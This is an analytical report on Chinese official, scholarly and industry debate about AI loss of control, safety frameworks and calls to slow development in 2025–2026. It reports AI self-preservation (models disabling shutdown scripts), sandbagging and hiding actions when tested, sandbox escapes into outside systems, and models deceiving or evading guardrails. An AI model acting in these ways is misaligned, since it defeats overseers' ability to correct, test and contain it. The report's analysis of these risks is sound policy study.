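Suppose a hospital's doctors approve every diagnosis from an AI system without reading it. They can still switch the system off, so they have not lost control in the sense that worries Hinton, but they have lost it in the broader sense because they no longer make the decisions. Zeng raised a similar concern in 2023 about people handing decisions to systems that could not understand them. A leadership that thinks of control in this broader sense might respond with rules about human review and do little about models that deceive their testers.

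Xiaomeng Lu saw more of a change than Arcesati did. Chinese leaders had usually left safety to the end of their remarks or listed it among other topics, but Xi gave inherent and secondary risks a prominent place. Lu said Xi had also talked more than usual about AI safety at a national science conference a few days earlier. She attributed the shift to Chinese models approaching the level of American ones and to the leaders' wish for influence abroad. More than 200 prominent figures had signed an international call for red lines in 2025, and China had reason to show such people that it shared their concerns. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

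Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected regulators to test models' capabilities more before release and to restrict what companies could publish. But Xi had also renewed his support for open-source AI, which she thought gave China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. These aims conflict because a developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it. Media reports had suggested that China might limit foreign access to some of its open models. Arcesati could not tell whether the reason was alignment or fear of losing valuable know-how.

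In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. This fits Schaefer's forecast of tighter regulation, but officials had been researching an AI law since 2023.

### Reactions in China

State media covered the speech as prominently as any other major speech by Xi, but concentrated on parts other than the sentence on loss of control. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026) opened with his call to develop AI for good and praised China for choosing the right course. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) led with economic growth. A Xinhua feature (2026) quoted his sentence about guiding AI with human wisdom, which immediately follows the one on loss of control, then turned to the exhibition. More than 200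 companies exhibited embodied AI, whereas the 2024 conference had displayed 25 humanoid robots.

State television interviewed Yao Xu of Fudan University about the speech for CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), which presented Xi as systematically setting out China's solutions. Yao's colleague Jiang Tianjiao wrote about the speech in the magazine *Beijing Review*, arguing for open-source code and shared technology. According to Fudan's summary of the article, the problems he saw were data security, risks to networks and the gap between rich and poor countries. Both men discussed the speech at length but said little about machines escaping control.

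Discussion at the conference itself was more specific, particularly about agents. Sacks heard speakers in the smaller forums ask whether an agent should have legal status and bear liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers for monitoring, from manufacture to decommissioning. The CAC also released an initiative on governing agents internationally.

For one of the forums, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan produced a report on changing risks and ethical responses "in the age of superintelligence". Their advisers included Duan Weiwen, who had defended the idea of a pause in 2023, and Fan Kefeng of a national standards institute. They prepared the report for the conference that Xi opened, so they probably didn't choose its subject in response to his speech.

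Company leaders disagreed about how close the danger was. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to go faster before they could "also feel the risks". Thorbecke (2026) objected in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that speeding up was the wrong answer for both countries. Xu's remark also casts some doubt on Lu's explanation, since it shows that a senior Chinese executive did not think the gap had closed.

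Chinese models had already provided evidence of the risk. The start-up Moonshot AI had released its powerful Kimi K3 model during the Shanghai conference. During a cybersecurity test in August, K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, co-wrote a paper warning that agents' behaviour could be "untrustworthy". Thorbecke also cited Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thought many foreigners underestimated Chinese laboratories' progress towards self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

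### Version 3.0 and self-accelerating AI

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) clearly draws on the July speech. The first sentence of its preface comes almost word for word from Xi, and the preface presents the framework as part of an answer to his four questions.

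The principle on preventing loss of control shows that wording can pass between TC260 and Xi in both directions. TC260 introduced the principle in 2025, ten months before Xi used the phrase about AI. Version 3.0 kept the heading and added his sentence on laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control. Xi's speech gave the principle much more authority.

TC260's warning had become more urgent. In 2024 it wrote only that it could not rule out future AI that copied itself and sought power, and in 2025 it imagined a sudden leap in intelligence. The 2026 preface describes an already visible "self-accelerating trend" in which models learn, optimise and repeatedly improve themselves. TC260 asked whether the speed and direction of this change might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it, and called for attention and vigilance.

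Gao Wen and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2021. If a system helps build a better version of itself, that version may do the same work faster, leaving people less time to check each version. However, Gao and colleagues expected catastrophe without sufficient countermeasures, while TC260 left the outcome as a question.

A separate box in the framework describes behaviour that TC260 attributed to industry reports:

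- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 did not name any company, but the third item closely resembles a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Events abroad in the same months as Xi's speech gave the committee new material, and they explain these examples better than the speech does.

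The first version listed uncontrollable AI under ethics and did not mention systems that deceive their designers. In 2026 TC260 listed deception, hidden abilities and disobedience among the inherent risks of models, along with invented facts and weak safeguards. Developers can look for these faults in a laboratory. TC260 still described escape from human control in general as a possible secondary risk, together with effects on society and culture. If Xi used the two terms in the same way, his phrase "inherent and secondary risks" would cover both these faults and the loss of control that could result from them.

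The framework also contains a long appendix on managing agents and calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risks. Its general principles still make innovation the "first priority". Both earlier versions had also come with a translation, though Thorbecke thought the release of this one in English showed that TC260 was addressing Western readers. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) explained the framework two days after its release. The article's editor's note credited the framework to the Chinese government, which made a standards committee's document sound more authoritative than it was.

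### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day before version 3.0 came out, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on AI in the CAC's own journal. Chen runs China's main intelligence and secret police agency. His essay, partly translated by Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, opens with a quotation from Xi's remarks at the April 2025 study session and tells readers to study eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI. The passage on risks then lists six:

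- **Political security.** Hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply. More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026.
- **Cyberattacks.** Advanced models make it much easier to find weaknesses in software and write malicious programs.
- **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect data, while careless Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products.
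- **Technological monopoly.** Some countries use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms can increase bias, automated decisions make responsibility unclear, and the law cannot keep up.
- **War.** AI is changing from a supporting tool into a central part of combat.

None of the six is about an AI system escaping human control. Chen came closest when he discussed open-source agents, including the "lobster" programs that many Chinese people had tried earlier in the year. He worried that outsiders might use them to take over a user's device, in which case a person would still be in control.

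For the second risk, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Martin (2026) pointed out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. A general warning about AI had become partly a warning about the United States. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that officials were rejecting American calls to slow development at the same time.

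Chen's job explains some of this emphasis. In an April essay in *Qiushi*, summarised in Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), he had listed six threats to the country, including subversion, terrorism and espionage. In September he applied many of the same concerns to AI. Two months after Xi's speech, a minister could thus write at length about AI *anquan* and give other dangers priority over loss of control. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) covered his call for a system to prevent AI risks and emphasised that technology was moving faster than the law.

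### Xi's exchanges with Donald Trump

Xi also made human control a theme of his diplomacy with US President Donald Trump. After they met in Beijing in May, their governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) hoped the two countries would share methods of testing AI for dangerous abilities, such as evading a human operator, but he did not expect a binding agreement.

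At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control. Trump resisted limits on the technology, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) reports the Chinese account of the talks, in which Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That phrase concerns what people do with AI, so it would cover a criminal who uses a model to attack a bank, but not a model that starts an attack by itself.

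The main practical result was a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke noted that such a channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that China had declined an American call on a crisis line during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The new name could cause the same confusion as *anquan*, since a diplomat who mentions super intelligence may now mean an ordinary chatbot.

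## "Not developing is the greatest insecurity": the limit on calls to pause, 2023–2026

In a July 2026 speech, Xi asked for safeguards that keep up with AI, but he didn't ask developers to wait for them. The best-known Chinese argument against waiting came from a businessman in 2023.

### Zhou Hongyi's reply to the pause letter

Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 responded to the pause letter on Weibo on 30 March 2023. In the version Global Times printed, he wrote that he was in the security business himself but firmly believed that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". A more literal translation is "not developing is the greatest insecurity".

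Zhou's argument depends on the double meaning of *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. The letter's signatories were worried about safety, whereas Zhou's reasons, as Liu reported them, were about a country's security: large models would start a new industrial revolution, raise productivity and make countries more competitive. All of this could be true even if the models were dangerous. Zhou came close to admitting the danger when he wrote that something beyond human imagination had happened in GPT's evolution, but he thought no individual could now decide how AI evolved.

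Zhou also overstated the letter's threat to Chinese companies. It called for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he estimated that Chinese companies needed about two years to reach that level. If every laboratory had complied, the Chinese ones could have kept working and narrowed the gap by six months.

Zhou soon stopped saying that it was too early to worry. In March 2024, speaking as a member of the national political advisory body, he told China Daily that AI was developing at an unimaginable speed and that the country should regulate its security. In May 2025 he warned a forum in Tianjin that an AI agent might shut down a production line if attackers took it over or it acted on a false belief. He proposed using security models to control other models, and 360 had trained one, according to 环球网's *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (2025). He still wanted regulators to leave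 enough room for innovation.

### A businessman's line or an official formulation?

Zhou's sentence does not seem to have become an official formulation. In October 2023, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used the phrase "equal weight to development and security" (发展和安全并重). Scholars repeat that phrase. Yao Xu (2025), for example, explained Chinese AI policy in those terms in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, written for the magazine *Beijing Review*.

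An official who cites "equal weight" can defend either a new data centre or a delay for safety tests. Zhou's phrase supports only the data centre, because it makes security a reason for development.

Still, his line fitted the government's approach. In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, the science minister, Wang Zhigang, had asked how to promote development while allowing for the good and bad sides of technology. In its 2026 framework, TC260 still called innovation the "first priority". Even Zhang Ya-Qin, who had signed the extinction statement, told a Beijing forum in March 2024 that developers should "simultaneously develop and govern", according to Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*. He wanted them to spend 10% of their funds on studying risk.

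None of these people needed Zhou to give them the idea. An official may have used the same words in a speech, since the sentence is simple enough for several people to come up with independently. But the available evidence suggests that Zhou, a businessman, held a view that matched policy, and it shows no sign that the party adopted his wording.

### The case against stopping, and the reply

Zhou's post was short, but it can be developed into a stronger argument:

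- The most capable systems are likely to be the most dangerous, and foreign companies build them.
- A country that is two years behind cannot remove this danger by stopping work on its own weaker models.
- Stopping would cost it economic growth, the expertise to recognise a dangerous system, the tools to defend itself against one, and influence over international rules.

The country would therefore suffer all the disadvantages of stopping and be no safer. This is a good argument against a pause by one country that is behind. It is a much weaker argument against a joint slowdown, and no argument against asking the leading companies to slow down, which a country in second place should arguably welcome.

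One reply is that a country behind in AI can still be harmed by a system built elsewhere. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 attacked a company unrelated to their task. An escaped system could reach a Chinese bank over the internet as easily as an American one. This gives China reason to care about what American laboratories do and to prepare defences, but it does not show that China should stop its own work.

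The other reply, which concerns China's own later models, is more damaging to Zhou's position. A two-year gap helps only if developers use it to prepare, and the gap has since shrunk. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimated that the American lead had narrowed from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. If Chinese companies wait until they reach the frontier to study its dangers, they may have only a few months between the first American warning and a dangerous model of their own.

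### Amodei's essay and the official response

The argument had its hardest test in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked developers to slow the rate at which their models become more capable. He called for this because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the internet.

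Chinese readers had an accurate account within hours. The financial news service 财联社 published *Anthropic掌门人呼吁放缓模型迭代 马斯克、奥尔特曼齐响应* (2026) online at 3:55 the next morning. The report included Amodei's explanation that, under a slowdown, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and secure them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. It also said that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him.

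The 2023 letter had not mentioned China, but Amodei discussed it at length. He wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation, and also that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. His plan, as the Shanghai news site Guancha summarised it in *Whether or Not AI Brakes, China Gets Dragged In* (2026), had three stages:

- Companies accept safety assessments by outsiders.
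- The leading companies in democracies agree on common safety standards.
- Governments with different political systems coordinate, with strict verification.

In the near term, Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. He asked the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the American models' answers. Four days earlier, American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation.

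From Beijing, the two halves of the plan looked like one, because the further behind China was, the more the United States could slow down. The world's extra safety would come from restrictions on China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also denied China computing power, as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. Rivals can sometimes cooperate on safety while one restricts the other's access to technology. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while the Americans restricted technology exports, but neither had to accept permanent second place as part of the agreement.

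On 13 September *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It wrote that Amodei really wanted to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). It also warned that excluding China would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control". *Global Times* thus accepted that people might lose control of AI, and used that risk to argue for including China.

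A Chinese version, which Beijing Daily posted the same afternoon, opened by describing the essay as an apparent call for "anti-involution" in the AI industry. "Involution" (内卷) is a popular Chinese word for exhausting, self-defeating competition, which the government has campaigned against in other industries. The writer made the comparison to suggest that the essay's apparent purpose hid another one, but it also shows that a supporter of slower development could use some of the government's own language.

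Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded the next day. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he objected to "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. "Fear-mongering" could refer to Amodei's fears about AI or his fears about China. Guo did not mention loss of control or explicitly reject a slowdown, but he clearly did not support one. The day before, President Trump had dismissed calls to slow down more bluntly, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

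### Slowing down and holding China back

Earlier articles help show which part of Amodei's plan caused the anger. In April 2023, *Science and Technology Daily* called the pause letter correct in spirit. In June 2026, the same newspaper attacked Anthropic over a policy paper that asked for tighter chip controls but did not propose a pause. Its article, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, accused the company of using Washington to weaken its competitors. *Global Times* made much the same complaint in September.

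A month later, the newspaper's Hu Dingkun went further in *Who Is the "Supervillain" of Global AI?* (2026). He argued that the American government was limiting the release of advanced models in the name of safety in order to keep other countries behind. Yet he ended by asking China and the United States to manage AI's safety risks together.

The newspaper had thus accepted a call for a pause that did not involve containment, but condemned containment even when no pause was proposed. The export controls are therefore a more likely cause of the hostility in September than the idea of a pause. The comparison is imperfect, because since the 2023 letter the leadership had also committed itself to general AI and Anthropic had become an unpopular messenger.

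Several Chinese writers separated the two questions. Guancha complained that Americans feared both losing control of AI and losing to China, but it also cited a Reuters commentary that AI might already be getting out of control. In *Amodei's Snap of the Fingers* (2026), the business commentary account Jinduan said Amodei's reasons for slowing down were sound. It explained that a bigger safety budget would not be enough, because alignment research, testing and similar work need time that companies cannot simply buy.

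Jinduan was much more suspicious of the timing. It calculated that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown by about $17 billion from April to May but only $5 billion from June to July, and suggested that a company whose growth was slowing might want its rivals to slow down. It wrote that when the leaders of a race ask for a speed limit, either there is a cliff ahead or they want to keep their lead for good, and its harshest guess was that both were true.

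She Zongming made a similar case in DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, using a martial arts novel as an analogy. In the novel, a master wins a dangerous manual that everyone is fighting over, locks it away and forbids his own students to study it. The other fighters trust him because he does not profit from it. She thought the fears about superintelligence were very reasonable but that Amodei, who sells AI models, could not fill the master's role.

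Hu Xijin, the former editor of *Global Times*, accepted that AI could be dangerous but presented the danger as an American problem. In an essay of 13 September, he compared American AI to a clever brain without a body that might cause trouble out of boredom. He thought Chinese AI was healthier because it had work to do in factories, hospitals and power grids. This is close to backwards on safety, since a system that runs a power grid can do more harm than one that only answers questions. Four days earlier, Hu had also written that Chinese models were only months behind American ones. If so, Chinese companies would soon face the same problems.

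Technology workers were often harsher than the newspapers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. Liu expected AI to match his work within six months to a year. He kept going because he thought other companies would build the same models if he held back, and his career would end either way.

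This is Zhou's argument applied to one person. It also explains why people who fear a race may want an agreement, since each might prefer that everyone slow down but gains nothing by slowing down alone. Liu instead concluded that the most advanced AI should be cheap and open, and compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.

Liu broke off a remark about communism in case censors blocked it, but he kept his bleak account of the AI race. The post was still online on 18 September, and the state-owned business service Yicai had covered it sympathetically. Commenters on Zhihu and the social media site Xiaohongshu mostly supported him, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmist. A Chinese engineer who wanted to defend the slowdown would therefore have faced hostile colleagues as well as any official disapproval.

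### Eric Xu's argument for catching up first

On 17 September a reporter asked Eric Xu of Huawei about the American calls to slow down. Xu answered that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". This sounds like Zhou's answer but concedes more, because Xu did not call the risks imaginary. He reasoned that American companies had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026).

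In the Chinese text that Huawei published on 5 October, quoted by the technology site IT Home, Xu added that Chinese companies might feel the same as the leading American ones once they reached that level. By this reasoning, a slowdown could be right for China later. Zhou's sentence rules out a slowdown at any stage, because a country can always develop further.

Xu also said that developers had to balance progress with managing risk. Coverage of his remarks was less balanced. The technology site Kuai Keji reported on 8 October that many industry commentators thought it suited China better to close the technical gap first and discuss risk control afterwards.

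Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agreed with part of Xu's premise. She thought people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there was faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). But Chinese developers can learn about dangerous models without building one. TC260 had just learned about them from industry reports, and since Kimi K3's sandbox test in August, at least one Chinese company already had first-hand experience to draw on.

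Huawei also has a commercial interest in the answer. It is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, and Xu said the same day that the company could not make enough to meet demand.

### "Better slow than sorry"

That month Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, wrongly told a conference that nobody in China talked about AI doom, and IT Home reported the remark. Eleven months earlier, Chinese scientists including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it.

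The proposal was stricter than the 2023 letter because it was not limited to six months, but it covered much less. A company could keep improving its chatbots and medical systems as long as it did not try to build something far more capable than people. That probably made it easier for Chinese scientists to sign, since no company yet had a superintelligent product and official documents referred to general AI.

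In February 2026 the state newspaper China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose full title ends "Better slow than sorry". It contains excerpts from an interview with Zeng Yi by Peng Fei, a commentator for the *People's Daily*. Zeng said it was "better to slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety" than to pursue quick success that might put humanity in irreversible danger.

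Zeng's reasons were technical as well as moral. Developers commonly train models to behave well by having people rate their answers. He expected this method to fail with a superintelligence, whose thoughts people might not understand, and warned that its abilities could turn a small error in its goals into a catastrophe. He thought such a system would need to develop its own empathy and moral intuition. Nobody knows how to make that happen or verify that it has, which strengthens his case for taking more time.

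Zeng asked for less than he had in 2023, since this time he named no company, model or duration. He also distinguished superintelligence from general AI, which he described as a tool with broad uses. This let him support slower work on superintelligence without opposing general AI, which the Five-Year Plan promoted a month later. The distinction may not hold in practice, because a general AI that can improve itself might be the last step before superintelligence.

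He also presented the argument as part of official policy, praising the Global AI Governance Initiative and saying that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Those countries would include China, though readers could easily take the remark as a comment on the United States.

The interview is evidence that a commentator from the party's main newspaper could raise the question, but it does not give the party's answer. *China Daily* stated that the views were not necessarily its own. Its editor's note mentioned that "some scientists" supported the superintelligence statement, but not that any of them were Chinese.

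### Which kinds of slowing people have proposed

Chinese people have publicly supported several kinds of slowdown, and the proposals differ in what they would stop.

| Proposal | Who supported it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others | A foreign statement, 2025 |
| Slow down work on superintelligence everywhere | Zeng | *China Daily*, 2026 |
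| Hold back any system that may cross a red line | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and others | Joint statements with foreign scientists, from 2024 |
| Pause models more powerful than GPT-4 | Zeng; writers in two state newspapers | A foreign letter and the Chinese press, spring 2023 |
| Slow down Chinese development alone | No prominent supporter known | |

Most of the supporters are senior scientists or former officials whose positions protect them. They usually speak in English or alongside foreigners, and ask all countries to act. Company leaders have signed red-line statements as individuals, but Zhou and Xu both argued for speed when reporters or the public were asking about a pause.

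There is no known order to censor calls for a pause. After Zeng signed the 2023 letter, Beijing's city government put him in charge of a new safety institute, a very different outcome from Jiang Yanyong's after SARS. *Global Times* was also able to ask its Chinese readers in 2023 whether to press the "pause button" on AI. Editors and scientists may avoid the last proposal in the table because they fear trouble, because they want China to catch up, or because they think Zhou was right about a country stopping alone. A clearer test of official tolerance would be whether a Chinese newspaper could publish a call for DeepSeek or Moonshot, by name, to delay its next model.

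## Repeating the official line or arguing about the risk

Few Chinese articles on AI risk call for slower AI development, and some only repeat what a leader has said. Counting the articles that mention loss of control is therefore a poor way to measure debate. Looking at their vocabulary is not much better, since a scholar with something new to say may start with the same official phrases as a propagandist.

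### Five questions

Five questions help to separate ritual affirmation (repeating a leader's position to show agreement) from argument. The examples are simplified.

| Does the writer... | Affirmation | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| make a claim someone could dispute? | AI must be safe and controllable | Filters cannot make today's models safe |
| explain a mechanism? | AI brings unprecedented risks | An agent may resist shutdown because it could not finish its task |
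| disagree with a named person? | Some people exaggerate | Zhou Hongyi was wrong that it was too early to worry |
| criticise a Chinese practice? | China takes AI safety seriously | Chinese companies test their models too late |
| propose something with a cost? | All sides should cooperate more | Developers should spend 10% of their funds on studying risk |

A writer who does any of these adds something to the official line, but some are easier than others. *Global Times* made disputable claims about a named person when it attacked Amodei in September 2026, while still following government policy closely. Criticising a Chinese practice or asking Chinese companies to give something up is harder, because it may offend people who matter to the writer.

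The test applies to what people write, not what they believe. For example, an official who repeats an official phrase may be sincerely worried about the risk, and a scholar may make a good argument mainly to win a grant.

### Commentaries around Xi's speech

On 19 July 2026, two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, Xinhua published a commentary headlined "Strengthen awareness of risk, ensure safety and controllability". The subtitle repeated Xi's call to join hands and build a just system of global AI governance. The headline fails the first question because nobody is likely to argue for less awareness of risk. It also names no danger.

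The *People's Daily* had printed almost the same call on 14 July, before Xi spoke. The article appeared under the name Huan Yu Ping, which the newspaper uses for one of its commentary columns. It began by urging the world to discard "the narrow thinking of zero-sum games" and build such a system together (Huan Yu Ping, 2026). That sentence does not identify anyone who thinks that way. The article's date shows that writers sometimes use a speech's phrases before the speech is given.

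Writers also keep repeating leaders' phrases months later. On 4 November, a contributor to the People's Daily opened an article about network security by quoting questions Xi asked in July about thinking machines.

### Zhou Bowen and the case against guardrails

In early June 2026, six weeks before the speech, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory criticised Chinese companies' approach to safety in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's official magazine. He argued that companies build a model first and add safety guardrails later, and that China should stop treating safety as an afterthought, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). A company that designs for safety from the start may have to delay a model or give up some of the model's abilities.

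At a forum of the Shanghai conference on 17 July, Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University, explained why guardrails might fail. A typical guardrail is a filter that checks a chatbot's answers. Gao said that once a model can reason, plan and use tools, it can work out what the filter misses, use those gaps to get past it, and deceive people strategically. He concluded that adding "patches" and "guardrails" had already stopped working, *Science and Technology Daily* reported.

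At the same forum Xiong Hui, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus, described three levels of protection:

- People do not dare to do harm with AI because the law would punish them.
- AI cannot do harm because its designers have built limits into its mathematics and algorithms.
- AI does not want to do harm because it shares human values.

Xiong said that most work was still at the first level, which relies on fear of punishment, and that the other two were a long way off. This is a serious admission, because that fear restrains the people who use AI but would not stop a model acting on its own.

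Zhou closed the conference's main forum that afternoon with a stricter rule than any in Xi's speech. He said people should never hand over decisions to AI faster than they can verify it, Jiemian News reported. Companies at the conference were promoting agents that act without step-by-step approval, and developers who followed the rule would probably have to delay some of those products.

Zhou's own laboratory shows how hard this is. It does some of China's best research on dangerous abilities, and it developed SafeWork-R1 as a model for building safety in from the start. But *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found no obvious fundamental difference between how SafeWork-R1 and other advanced models were trained.

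### Dong Ting on who defines the danger

Other scholars have argued about how people should understand AI risk. In a September 2025 essay in *China Daily*, Dong Ting asked why governments that agree on AI's dangers go straight back to competing, and answered that they are also competing to define those dangers.

Governments usually identify a danger and then write rules for it. Dong argued that nobody can prove whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination or a superintelligence that takes over, so each side can choose the definition that suits it. American talk of existential risk presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. European talk of ethics builds on Europe's experience of regulating data. Companies likewise promote the safety methods they are best at.

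Dong also put China on the list, describing its slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" as a narrative that challenges Western dominance. The criticism was mild, and the only companies she named were American, but she was telling readers of a state newspaper that China's position served China's interests.

She proposed that countries stop seeking a single worldwide framework and try different models of governance. That would mean giving up a common minimum standard. If one country's loose rules let a dangerous system escape, the system could harm countries with strict rules.

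Her argument also explains less than it seems to, because a company may promote a warning for selfish reasons and still be right. Dong accepted that technical research and emergency plans are necessary however people define the risk. Engineers have since been able to study actual events, the test escapes of 2026, which should make the danger a little less open to interpretation.

### The nuclear analogy

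In *Crossing the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, published in a Peking University journal, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) disagreed by name with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, who wanted governments to restrict the spread of the most advanced systems much as they restrict nuclear technology. They also named and disagreed with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who had recommended nuclear arms control as a guide to preventing an AI arms race.

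Su and Jia, who teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gave three main reasons why the comparison fails:

- **Materials.** A nuclear weapon requires scarce uranium or plutonium and large plants that inspectors can monitor. AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, which spread more easily. In this respect they thought AI was more like solar power.
- **Knowledge.** Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, though not always who has it. With AI, regulators and developers share a "common ignorance" (共同无知) of what the danger will be and where it will appear.
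- **Politics.** The United States and the Soviet Union led two separate blocs. The American and Chinese economies depend on each other, and many other countries and companies influence AI.

They also thought the analogy could do harm. It makes AI seem like a matter for secret military research. It also reminds countries that the nuclear treaty restricted latecomers, which may tempt them to rush ahead before anyone writes the rules.

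The opponents Su and Jia discussed at length are all foreign. But they also rejected the view that China and the United States could learn from Soviet-American cooperation on non-proliferation, and a footnote cites the Chinese scholar Zhu Rongsheng and co-authors for that view. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua had made a similar comparison in the Chinese *Global Times* in 2023. Su and Jia also warned that overwhelming attention to AI might make a country miss the next important technology. This is the closest they came to criticising Chinese policy, and they softened it by calling the current priority given to AI understandable.

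The argument about materials is the easiest to attack. Training the most capable models still takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so governments may be able to monitor chips much as they monitor uranium. If AI does spread easily, an escaped or misused model is harder to contain, which is a reason to act earlier.

Their conclusion suits the Chinese government, which supports open-source AI and opposes American export controls. But they gave reasons that Bengio could answer, so they were making an argument and not just repeating the official line. They also wanted experts to calm the public and stop turning every discussion to superintelligence. Scholars who want less talk of losing control can therefore be part of a genuine debate about AI risk.

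### Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and disagreement without replies

Su and Jia were unusual in naming their opponents. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo, two of China's most senior AI scientists, have held quite different views for years. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares their views but includes no reply by either man to the other.

Huang signed the 2023 pause letter. In a mid-2025 interview he claimed, implausibly, that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, but he also said slowing down was the wrong approach. He argued that if a spear seems too sharp, people should build a stronger shield instead of dulling the spear. This works only if developers can build the shield in time, and Huang doubted they would ever invest as much in dealing with risks as in development. The Beijing academy he chairs has produced little safety research.

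Zhang Bo of Tsinghua thought that the more intelligent a machine is, the less completely people can control it. He said developers who want intelligent machines "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" and have to allow them some freedom and initiative.

Zhang's view directly challenges the official demand that AI stay "always under human control". If he is right, the government has to choose how much control to give up for a more capable system. He did not present this as criticism of the leadership, and he wanted thorough evaluation of AI systems and legal limits on their misuse. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards, which gives him a reason to emphasise such problems.

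China News Service reported an equally indirect disagreement between two speakers at a Beijing forum on 25 July 2026. Zeng Yi said his team had listed 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and seen fewer than 30 of them in current models, so many risks might still be hidden. As in his February interview, he proposed giving models empathy and a moral sense of their own. Chen Xiaoping, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, was more concerned about failing infrastructure and unclear responsibility for accidents. He asked for better-labelled data, compliance with each industry's rules and human checks where necessary.

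Chen's measures are much easier to write into a standard than Zeng's, but they would do little about a model that hides its behaviour from its testers. The report does not record either speaker saying this to the other.

### Affirmation as cover for an argument

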